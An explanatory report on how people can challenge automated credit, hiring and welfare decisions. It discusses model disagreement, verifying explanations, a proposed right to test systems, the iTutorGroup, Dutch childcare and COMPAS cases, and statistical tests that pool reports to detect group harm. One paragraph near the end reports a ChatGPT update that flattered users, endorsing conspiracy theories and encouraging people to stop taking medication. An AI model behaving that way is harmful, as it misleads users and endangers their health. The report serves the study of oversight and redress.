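Freiesleben and colleagues count such disagreement as evidence that can justify overturning a decision. It shows that she might have got the loan if the bank's software had started from a different random number, which is a good reason for a person to review her case. But the smaller share is never more than half, so this figure alone cannot show that the refusal was probably wrong. Even if the models agree, the bank could still be wrong, because 100 models trained on the same flawed data can all make the same mistake.

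To produce this figure, the bank would have to build many models and check that each was accurate and fair enough to use. It could also choose models that agree with its decision. To prevent this, Freiesleben and colleagues recommend drawing the models at random and without reference to the person's data.

### Facts the bank left out

Now suppose the borrower does earn €2,300, so the record is accurate and 0.66 is a fair estimate for people with her income and debts. But she has signed a contract for a job that pays €3,200 and starts next month. The bank's form has no field for this. If the new job makes her likely enough to repay, it is what Freiesleben and colleagues call overruling evidence. Their example is a student accused of cheating who can produce handwritten notes, earlier drafts or the version history of her essay.

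They base this on the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's principle that people should form beliefs on all the evidence they have. They also offer a proof that, with ideal models, extra information never increases the average number of wrong decisions. The proof works for a threshold of 0.5 but not for every threshold. Suppose 80 per cent of a group would repay a loan. A bank with a threshold of 0.75 lends to them all and is wrong in 20 per cent of cases. New information then splits the group into two halves, with repayment rates of 70 and 90 per cent. The bank now refuses the first half and is wrong in 40 per cent of cases overall. It still does better by its own standards, because a threshold of 0.75 implies that a bad loan costs it three times as much as a wrongful refusal, but the people it now wrongly refuses are worse off.

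A fact the bank neglected is hard for a borrower to use because the bank has no model that takes it into account. The borrower has to explain why it matters, and someone at the bank needs the authority to act on it. The bank has most reason to listen if its model is not very accurate or its estimate for her is uncertain. Some refusals are wrong even though no evidence could show it, such as the refusal of a borrower who would have repaid only because she later won the lottery.

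### Can the borrower trust the explanation?

The example so far assumes that the bank is honest. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) shows that someone who gets a single explanation from a remote service cannot check whether it is honest. The borrower can check that the explanation fits her own data and result, but not whether the stated reason decided her case or would lead to the same result for someone else. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Austrian court doubted the explanation given to CK because it contradicted her result. A false explanation that fitted her result might have gone unnoticed.

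Comparing the explanations given to different people can help show that a decision was wrong. If two borrowers match in everything the bank says it considers but get different decisions, the bank has used something it didn't disclose.

Such contradictions can be hard to find. Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 models on German credit data, then changed applicants' employment, age, sex and marital status, and status as foreigners. Changing all four altered 4.25 per cent of decisions, while changing only sex and marital status altered 0.27 per cent. At those rates, a user would need about 107 to 1,704 pairs of applications to be 99 per cent sure of finding a contradiction, depending on which details are changed. (The paper gives 160 to 2,555 pairs, but those figures correspond to 99.9 per cent certainty.) One borrower can't submit that many, and the service could block her if she tried. Finding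 no contradiction would not prove the bank honest, although severe discrimination is generally easier to detect.

An auditor with access to the model and its records can rerun the borrower's case, see whether it gets the same score, and change the factor named in the explanation to check whether it had the stated effect. But the auditor has to know that this is the model the bank used when it made the decision.

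Cryptography could help with that. The bank would publish a digital fingerprint of its model without revealing the model. With each score, it would supply a mathematical proof that the model with that fingerprint had produced the score from the stated data. Le Merrer and Trédan knew of no such method for explanations in 2019, but researchers have since developed proofs for models' outputs and for some explanation methods, including LIME. Producing a proof takes far more computing than running the model, which matters less for a small credit model than for a large language model. A proof also doesn't show that the declared model is fair or that the income in the file is correct. And if an employee makes the final decision, the proof can't show how the score affected it.

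### What happened in 168 legal cases

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) examined 168 legal cases from 2012 to 2025 about automated decisions in areas including hiring, credit, welfare and criminal justice. A case counted as a success if it led to a settlement of at least $50,000, a judgment or order for the people affected, or a formal finding against the organisation. Among the cases that had ended, 101 of the 109 in which people had some access to evidence about the system succeeded, compared with 1 of the 11 in which they had none. In four of the cases without access, the organisation had given a detailed explanation, and all four failed.

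These figures do not show that access would help everyone else as much. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, and people may drop a case once the evidence shows that nothing went wrong. Judges may also grant access more readily in cases that already look strong. Stewart acknowledges these selection effects and claims only to show where challenges fail, not that access makes them succeed.

The way cases were classified adds further doubt. One researcher classified them all, and in unclear cases counted people as having access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system. A case could therefore count as one with access because it was well prepared. Other tables in the paper have 13 finished cases without access instead of 11. Stewart also counts six lawsuits against online platforms as failures despite full access, and attributes the failures to Section 230, a US law that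 protects platforms from liability for what users post. But at least two of these lawsuits, *Gonzalez v. Google* and *Twitter v. Taamneh*, ended before the parties had exchanged evidence about the algorithms.

### A right to test the system

Stewart proposes letting people test a system with altered inputs after a decision goes against them, without having to sue. They would have 30 days to ask for access to a test version and could try up to 50 inputs. For each, they would see the score and how it ranks against other people's, but not the model's inner workings. The organisation would have to keep the version that made the decision, and if it did not, the person would get the benefit of the doubt.

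In Stewart's invented example, a 58-year-old engineer scores 0.42 in a hiring test with a pass mark of 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. The employer doesn't have to hire her, but it must explain why the year should matter. A shift of more than 15 percentile points would also be grounds for an appeal, even if the applicant still failed.

This is the what-if access that Freiesleben and colleagues recommend, put to a different use. The borrower with the wrong income enters the true value to learn what the bank should have decided, while the engineer enters a false one to learn how the tool treats a person who doesn't exist. Her result alone shows at most an error in a case similar to hers, but it becomes strong evidence if the law or the employer's own policy forbids using the factor she changed. The applicant who scored 2.1 could fill the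 gap in his work history and see whether his score rose. If it did, he would know that the gap had counted against him, but he would still need the law, or results for many applicants, to show that it shouldn't have.

People could use such tests to learn how to cheat, and competitors could use them to copy a model. Huang and Grote add that repeated queries can expose sensitive information, so protecting privacy also requires limiting them. Stewart argues that 50 queries cover less than 1 per cent of the possibilities in a typical system. This is less reassuring for simple models, since anyone could work out the loan formula above from three well-chosen queries. They would still need a higher income or smaller debts to benefit honestly. For fraud detection, where people have more to gain from evading the system, Stewart would give access only to licensed representatives.

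Organisations could also cheat by making the test version behave better than the live one, much as some carmakers programmed cars to pass emissions tests. Stewart suggests unannounced official tests, compulsory logs and penalties. People will also disagree in good faith about which changes should make no difference. For example, an employer may have a good reason to prefer "25 years' experience" to "extensive experience". The 15-point limit is provisional because it relies partly on informal tests of how much scores vary by chance.

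Many people would not know what to test. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient with a headache who knows everything about her own life but not which part matters to the doctor. They suggest help from case workers who know the field and have seen earlier cases. Stewart proposes a standard set of 10 to 15 tests for factors such as age, sex and disability, along with publicly funded help. Under the US Fair Housing Act of 1968, trained testers have long looked for discrimination by sending landlords matched applicants. People looking for a home rarely do this themselves.

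### The applicant who changed her birth date

One job applicant ran such a test without any right to it. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. iTutorGroup, Inc*, a woman over 55 applied to teach English online to students in China, and the company's software automatically rejected her. When she applied again with a later birth date, she got an interview. K-12 Dive, an education news site, reports from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's (EEOC) complaint that she reapplied about a day later and changed nothing else.

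She complained to the EEOC, which sued iTutorGroup in May 2022. The agency alleged that the software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, and that this cost more than 200 applicants their chance of a job. The company denied the allegations but agreed to pay $365,000 in a settlement that a judge approved in September 2023. It also had to stop asking for birth dates before making a job offer.

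According to Stewart, the EEOC won the case by examining results across many applicants, but accounts of the complaint suggest that one woman's comparison of two applications came first. Her comparison was strong evidence because she changed only one fact, the result changed with it, and the law forbids employers to reject people for being over a certain age.

Few applicants could copy her success. The law firm Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) points out that the complaint describes a simple rule based on date of birth, though the press often called this an AI case. If a model combines hundreds of factors, changing one might not alter the result even if the model discriminates. She also had to submit a false birth date, and she could have lost the job if the company had hired her and found out. An official test would have avoided that risk.

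### What the person needs

- **The data the organisation used, as stored.** The borrower could not tell from "€500 more" that the bank had her income wrong.
- **The score and the threshold.** A correction from €2,300 to €2,700 would have left her below 0.75, while a correction to €3,000 would have got her the loan.
- **A limited chance to rerun the decision, on the version that made it.** This is how she can show that a mistake in the record mattered. The iTutorGroup applicant used a second application to show that her age had.
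- **The share of equally good models that would have decided differently.** Freiesleben and colleagues prove that the smaller share is a minimum for the chance that such a model misjudges her.
- **A way to submit new facts to someone who can change the decision.** A model cannot take account of a signed job contract if the form has no field for it.
- **An independent check on the explanation.** Le Merrer and Trédan show that she can't verify a single explanation herself, so she needs other people's results to compare, an auditor or a cryptographic proof.
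- **Help in choosing what to test.** Huang and Grote's patient with a headache has all the facts, but needs a doctor to ask the right question.

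## How can many affected people together detect misaligned behaviour?

Some faults can't be detected from any single case. Suppose a fair hiring tool would offer interviews for one application in 40, but the supermarket's tool offers them for only one in 80 when the applicant has a gap in their work history. A man with such a gap who applies for 20 jobs has a 78 per cent chance of getting no interview. With the fair tool he would still have a 60 per cent chance of getting none, so he learns very little from his 20 rejections. But if people with gaps send 8,000 applications between them, they would get about 200 interviews with the fair tool and about 100 with the supermarket's, a difference much too large to be chance.

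Discrimination against a group is a difference in rates between groups. One person's result can't reveal it, so somebody has to bring many people's results together. In the Netherlands this happened slowly, through complaints, while in Florida journalists did it with public records.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards childcare and reclaims it from those who were not entitled to it. In 2013 it adopted a model that scored applications by how likely they were to contain errors or fraud. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship, and people without it got higher risk scores. The tax authority suspended payments to parents the model selected and investigated them. Its officials could not see what had produced a score, and parents who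 asked what they had done wrong often got no answer.

Each parent knew at once that their payments had stopped, but could not easily find out how many others had lost theirs. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman reported on 232 such families. The Venice Commission's *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021), by the Council of Europe's advisers on constitutional law, explains that the tax authority had stopped payments to whole groups of parents while investigating a childminding centre. Its anti-fraud team assumed that 80 per cent of recipients were "bad", but found no fraud. The families all used the same centre, which probably made the pattern easier to spot.

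Even then, officials saw the affair as an isolated case that they had resolved, according to the parliamentary inquiry report *Unprecedented injustice* (House of Representatives of the States General, 2020). The tax authority's chief legal adviser had warned of serious problems in a 2017 memo, but parliament did not receive the full text until December 2020. The parents' lawyers got the affair into the media, and it became a national scandal in 2018. Two official reports in March 2020 showed that the problems went well beyond the first families. The cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021.

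The role of nationality took longest to establish. The Dutch data-protection authority reported on it in July 2020, seven years after the tax authority adopted the model. The tax authority should have deleted its records of dual nationality in 2014 but still held them for over 1.4 million people in May 2018, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). It also admitted giving 11,000 people extra scrutiny because they had dual nationality, according to DutchNews.nl (2020). The data-protection authority later fined it €2.75 million, according to IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*.

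Parents could not have learned from their own letters that the system used citizenship as an input. Counting complaints by nationality might have pointed to it years earlier, but parents could complain only to a telephone call centre.

### ProPublica and the COMPAS scores

COMPAS is software that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of committing another crime. In Broward County, Florida, judges used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published a study of COMPAS, and *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the study's method.

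ProPublica's journalists asked the county sheriff for the scores under Florida's open-records law and received those of all 18,610 people scored in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 people scored before trial and used names and dates of birth to match them with court and jail records up to April 2016. (In a sample of 400, they found errors in 3.75 per cent of the matches.) They checked who had been arrested for a new crime within two years. Among defendants who had not been arrested again, 45 per cent of black defendants had a medium or high risk score, compared with 23 per cent of white defendants. Among those who had, low scores were more common for white defendants (48 per cent) than for black defendants (28 per cent).

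A defendant could not have discovered this from his own case. Someone with a score of 8 who stays out of trouble learns only that the prediction was wrong for him, and any imperfect tool makes some wrong predictions. The study came out more than three years after the county produced the earliest of these scores. Much of that delay was unavoidable, because the study had to track defendants for two years to see who reoffended. The journalists could do this without the cooperation of the supplier, Northpointe, which kept its exact calculations secret, as ProPublica noted in its main article. But they needed an open-records law to get the scores, and no such law would get them a supermarket's hiring scores.

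Northpointe defended the scores by a different measure, according to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019). Similar shares of higher-scoring defendants reoffended in both groups, 63 per cent of black defendants and 59 per cent of white defendants. Researchers then proved that an imperfect tool generally cannot treat two groups equally by both measures if the groups reoffend at different rates. An invented example shows why. In each of two groups of 100 people, a tool flags 60 per cent of those who will reoffend, and 60 per cent of the people it flags do reoffend.

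| | Will reoffend | Flagged correctly | Flagged wrongly | Share of non-reoffenders flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50 | 30 | 20 | 20 of 50, or 40% |
| Group B | 20 | 12 | 8 | 8 of 80, or 10% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, yet a harmless person in group A is four times as likely to get one as a harmless person in group B. Affected people can establish this difference by pooling their results, but whether it counts as misaligned behaviour depends on which kind of equality the law or the operator's promises require.

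### A test that works on reports alone

Most affected people have neither an ombudsman's investigation nor a sheriff's database to draw on. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that needs only voluntary reports about one system. People who believe the system treated them badly submit reports that include facts such as their age and sex. The organisation collecting the reports then checks whether any group sends more of them than expected for its size.

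Let *μ*₀ be a group's share of everyone the system has affected, and *μ* its long-run share of the reports. For each group, the test compares two hypotheses:

- Null hypothesis: *μ* < *β* × *μ*₀
- Alternative: *μ* > *β* × *μ*₀

*β* is the degree of overrepresentation that would justify an alarm. If people with gaps in their work history make up 20 per cent of applicants and 35 per cent of reports, they are overrepresented by a factor of 0.35 / 0.20 = 1.75.

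This does not yet mean that the tool harms them 1.75 times as often, because they may simply report more readily. Dai and colleagues therefore compare the number of reports with the number of people harmed. If a group sends at most *b* times as many reports per harmed person as the whole population does, then:

Group's risk of harm ÷ average risk ≥ *β* / *b*

With *b* = 1.25, people with gaps face at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4 times the average risk. For example, suppose the tool wrongly rejects 1,000 of 10,000 applicants, and 200 reports arrive, or 20 for every 100 people harmed. People with gaps send 70 of those reports. If they send 25 reports for every 100 people harmed in their group, the tool has harmed 280 of them. That is 14 per cent of the 2,000 applicants with gaps, compared with 10 per cent of all applicants.

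The conclusion depends on *b*, which nobody can work out from the reports. The value of 1.25 comes from the paper's example and may be too low. When the researchers simulated every refused mortgage applicant sending a report, the most extreme group sent 2.3 times as many reports per harmed person as the average. If people with gaps reported at that rate, a ratio of 1.75 would not be evidence of extra harm.

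### How many reports are enough?

Seven of the first 20 reports could come from people with gaps by luck. If their true share were 20 per cent, seven or more would still turn up about 9 per cent of the time. The danger of a false alarm grows if someone checks again after every new report and for every group. The test allows for this by setting a threshold that rises with the number of reports, *t*. In its simplest form, it flags a group once the group's reports reach

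*t* × *β* × *μ*₀ + ½ √(2.07 × *t* × ln(*k* × (2 + log₂ *t*)² / *α*))

where *k* is the number of groups and *α* the accepted risk of ever flagging any group wrongly. The part before the plus sign is the number of reports the group would send if it were overrepresented by exactly *β*. The rest is a margin for luck, which grows more slowly than *t*.

To show that people with gaps face any extra risk, the supermarket's critics would set *β* at 1.25, to cancel out the assumed over-reporting. With ten groups and an *α* of 10 per cent, the test would flag people with gaps after about 490 reports. At that point the threshold is roughly 123 + 49 = 172, and people with gaps have sent 35 per cent of the reports, also about 172. A single vacancy with 400 applicants could not produce 490 reports, so the reports would have to cover many vacancies, and perhaps every employer that uses the tool.

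Another version of the test usually needs fewer reports. It works like a gambler who starts with one euro and keeps betting that the next report will come from the group. If the group is not overrepresented by *β*, the gambler should not expect to make a profit. With ten groups and the same *α*, the test raises the alarm once the gambler has 100 euros. If the group is not overrepresented by *β*, the chance of this ever happening is at most 1 per cent.

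### Vaccine and mortgage results

Dai and colleagues tried the method on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after Covid-19 vaccination in the United States. Patients, doctors and manufacturers send such reports to a national database. With *β* at 2, the betting version would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241. Doctors at first noticed only that myocarditis seemed common after vaccination, and later studies identified young men as the group most at risk. But the researchers chose myocarditis because they already knew the answer, whereas in early 2021 somebody would have needed a reason to single it out from all the other conditions.

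The mortgage test was harder, with 115 groups by age, sex and race instead of 29. It used 2019 data from three large US lenders. The harm was being refused a mortgage despite having a healthy level of debt relative to income. Nobody had reported anything, so the researchers simulated reports from refused applicants. The table gives the betting version's average results over 100 runs, with the true relative risk of the group it flagged first.

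| Who reports most | Reports needed, *β* = 1.2 | True relative risk | Reports needed, *β* = 1.8 | True relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| All refused applicants equally | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Applicants with poor finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

The test correctly identified groups that were worse off even when most reports came from people the lender may have had good reason to refuse. But demanding stronger evidence by raising *β* from 1.2 to 1.8 multiplied the number of reports needed by between 11 and 26. A quicker version of the test with looser guarantees was less reliable. In one setting it stopped after an average of 271 reports, and the groups it flagged had an average relative risk of only 1.05.

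### What the test needs from disclosure

**People must know that a system was used.** If nobody gets a notice about the tool, there are no reports to test. Suppose instead that only a third of applicants with gaps get a notice, perhaps because the rest apply through an agency that does not pass it on, while all other applicants get one. The reports from applicants with gaps fall from 70 to about 23, out of a new total of 153. These applicants make up 20 per cent of all applicants but only 15 per cent of reports, so the group the tool harms most looks better off than average.

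**Reports must name the system and the version.** Suppose an update introduced the fault. Of 200 reports about the new version, 70 come from people with gaps. Of 600 about the old version, 120 do, which matches their share of applicants. Someone who can't separate the versions sees 190 out of 800, or 1.19 times that share. Dividing by 1.25 gives a relative risk of at least 0.95, which is no longer evidence of harm. Mixing reports about two suppliers' tools has the same effect. Applicants can give the name and version only if the employer has told them.

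**The method requires knowing the make-up of the whole affected population.** If the supermarket does not publish *μ*₀, the share of its applicants with employment gaps, outsiders might use the share in the national workforce instead. Suppose that this is 20 per cent and that people with gaps make 35 per cent of the reports, which gives a ratio of 1.75. If the supermarket's part-time jobs attract many people returning from caring for children, people with gaps might also make up 35 per cent of its applicants, and the ratio would be a false alarm. If they make up only 10 per cent of applicants, the true ratio is 3.5, twice the outsiders' estimate.

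Medical authorities know roughly who has been vaccinated, and US law requires large lenders to publish data on their mortgage applicants. Employers rarely publish anything similar, and New York's bias audits cover only sex and ethnicity. The operator of a camera in a shopping street may not even know who walked past it.

### Where reports can go today

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete scheme in which affected people report on a particular system, somebody combines the reports over time to evaluate it, and certain results lead to action. The affected people can include non-users, such as patients whose doctor uses an AI note-taker. Dai, Raji and colleagues knew of no public scheme of this kind in mainstream use for AI. Existing channels each cover part of this process.

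| Channel | Can non-users report? | Does anyone combine the reports? |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints under Article 85 of the AI Act | Yes | The authority may, but Article 85 does not require it |
| Serious-incident reports under Article 73 of the AI Act | No, companies report | Not to compare groups of affected people |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Yes, about critical safety incidents | Anonymised yearly totals from 2027 |
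| Developers' flaw-reporting forms | Often, if they know whose model it was | Developers mostly handle flaws one by one |
| Public incident databases | Yes, in some | Counts of incidents across all systems |

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. Serious incidents include deaths and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so a discriminatory hiring tool could qualify. Like other high-risk duties, this one probably won't cover hiring tools before December 2027. Providers also have to notice a breach before they can report it, and Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that some incidents with diffuse effects come to light only if affected people report them. They also find that the European Commission's reporting template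 concentrates on harm to users, which in a hiring case would mean the recruiter.

Anyone can report through California's channel, in line with *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which describes how reporting systems in other fields typically require businesses to report and allow the public to. But the channel is for critical safety incidents, such as deaths from a loss of control over a powerful model. New York defines these incidents the same way, so an applicant has nothing to report under either law.

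Developers' forms for reporting flaws grew out of computer security. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) explain in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* that security researchers usually report a flaw privately and publish it once the company has had time to fix it. This suits flaws that one person can demonstrate, but a single rejection is not enough to demonstrate a flaw. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 channels run by developers, security bodies and incident databases. Most of the forms collect only a model's name or leave further details to an open text box, so the reports often could not be sorted by version. There is also little evidence that developers share reports with competitors whose models may have the same flaw. The researchers' own tool, also called FLARE-AI, can send one report to many recipients at once, but it stores no reports by default, so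 a recipient would have to count them.

The AI Incident Database and AIAAIC accept submissions from anyone, while the OECD's monitor gathers news reports. All three cover incidents involving any AI system, so they can show that a type of incident is becoming more common in the news, but not how often a particular tool harms a particular group. They also miss whatever journalists miss, as *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, acknowledges. Slow harms rarely produce a reportable event. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children and found that every account came from a third party, such as a journalist or regulator, rather than a child. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes extending Article 73 to incidents of every type, which would bring in many more reports, though still from companies.

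Collecting complaints is not enough. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint it receives to the bank concerned, which has to respond. Academics have found troubling patterns in these complaints, but Dai and colleagues wrote in 2026 that they knew of no enforcement or legislation that resulted. The vaccine database works better because officials monitor it for unusual numbers of reports about a vaccine and investigate when they find them.

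People occasionally combine their evidence through social media. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and users posted examples of it endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication. Likes and reposts showed how widespread the problem was, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. But this fault affected users everywhere and made for entertaining posts, whereas a rejection email will not spread in the same way.

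Who runs a scheme matters too. The supermarket could fix its tool quickly, but it could also ignore the results or keep them to itself. A union or charity would have less reason to hide the results, but it can't change the tool and may run out of money. UberCheats, a browser extension that helped couriers check their pay, no longer exists. A public authority that could demand both the applicant totals and a correction seems the best choice, provided it does the work.

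### Retaliation, false reports and invisible faults

Reporting is riskier for a courier or cashier than for a rejected applicant, because the company still controls the worker's shifts. Only 3 of the 12 channels that Longpre and colleagues compared allow anonymous reports. Even without a name, a manager may recognise someone from a report that gives their age, sex and depot, yet the test needs such details. An outside body could keep the individual reports and give the employer only totals for large groups, much as researchers have pooled drivers' trip records.

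Fear also distorts the result. If a group faces 1.4 times the average risk of harm, but fear reduces its reports per harmed person to 0.7 times the average, its share of reports is 0.98 times its share of the population. The test therefore detects no disparity, and an employer that intimidates the people it harms looks fair. This is why a test that raises no alarm is weak evidence that a system is sound.

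False reports can have the opposite effect. Suppose 40 of 200 honest reports come from people with gaps, which matches their share of applicants. A campaign group or a rival supplier then adds 50 fake reports that claim to come from people with gaps. Such people now appear to account for 90 of the 250 reports, or 36 per cent, slightly more than in the example of real harm. An employer could reduce this risk by putting a single-use code in every rejection email, so that only real applicants could report, and only once. The codes would also help the body running the scheme match each report to the right version of the tool.

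Codes don't stop honest mistakes, which will be common, because applicants usually can't tell whether a rejection was wrong. Dai and colleagues give a second formula for this. Let *T* be the rate at which harmed members of a group report, and *F* the rate for unharmed members, both as multiples of the average reporting rate for the whole population. Provided that harmed people report more readily than unharmed ones:

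Share of the group harmed ≥ (*β* − *F*) / (*T* − *F*)

With *β* = 1.5, *T* = 2 and *F* = 1, at least half the group has suffered harm. If *F* is 1.5 instead, the minimum falls to zero, because mistaken reports could explain the whole excess. Because these rates are guesses, investigators should examine the system's records before anyone treats an alarm as a finding of discrimination.

The method cannot detect a fault that harms everyone equally, because no group is overrepresented. If the tool misread a tenth of all applications at random, each group would complain in proportion to its size. A rise in the total number of reports might reveal the fault, but only if someone knew how many to expect.

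Some faults go unreported because the people affected cannot perceive them. A woman does not notice when a shop's camera wrongly stores her face, and a man who never sees a job advertisement because software showed it to younger people has no rejection to report. Detecting such faults requires either complete records, like those ProPublica obtained in Florida, or an authority that can inspect the system, as in the Dutch nationality case. Another option is not to use such systems. In May 2026 a Dutch state commission urged the government to stop profiling citizens through large-scale data analysis to detect fraud and crime, according to NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026).
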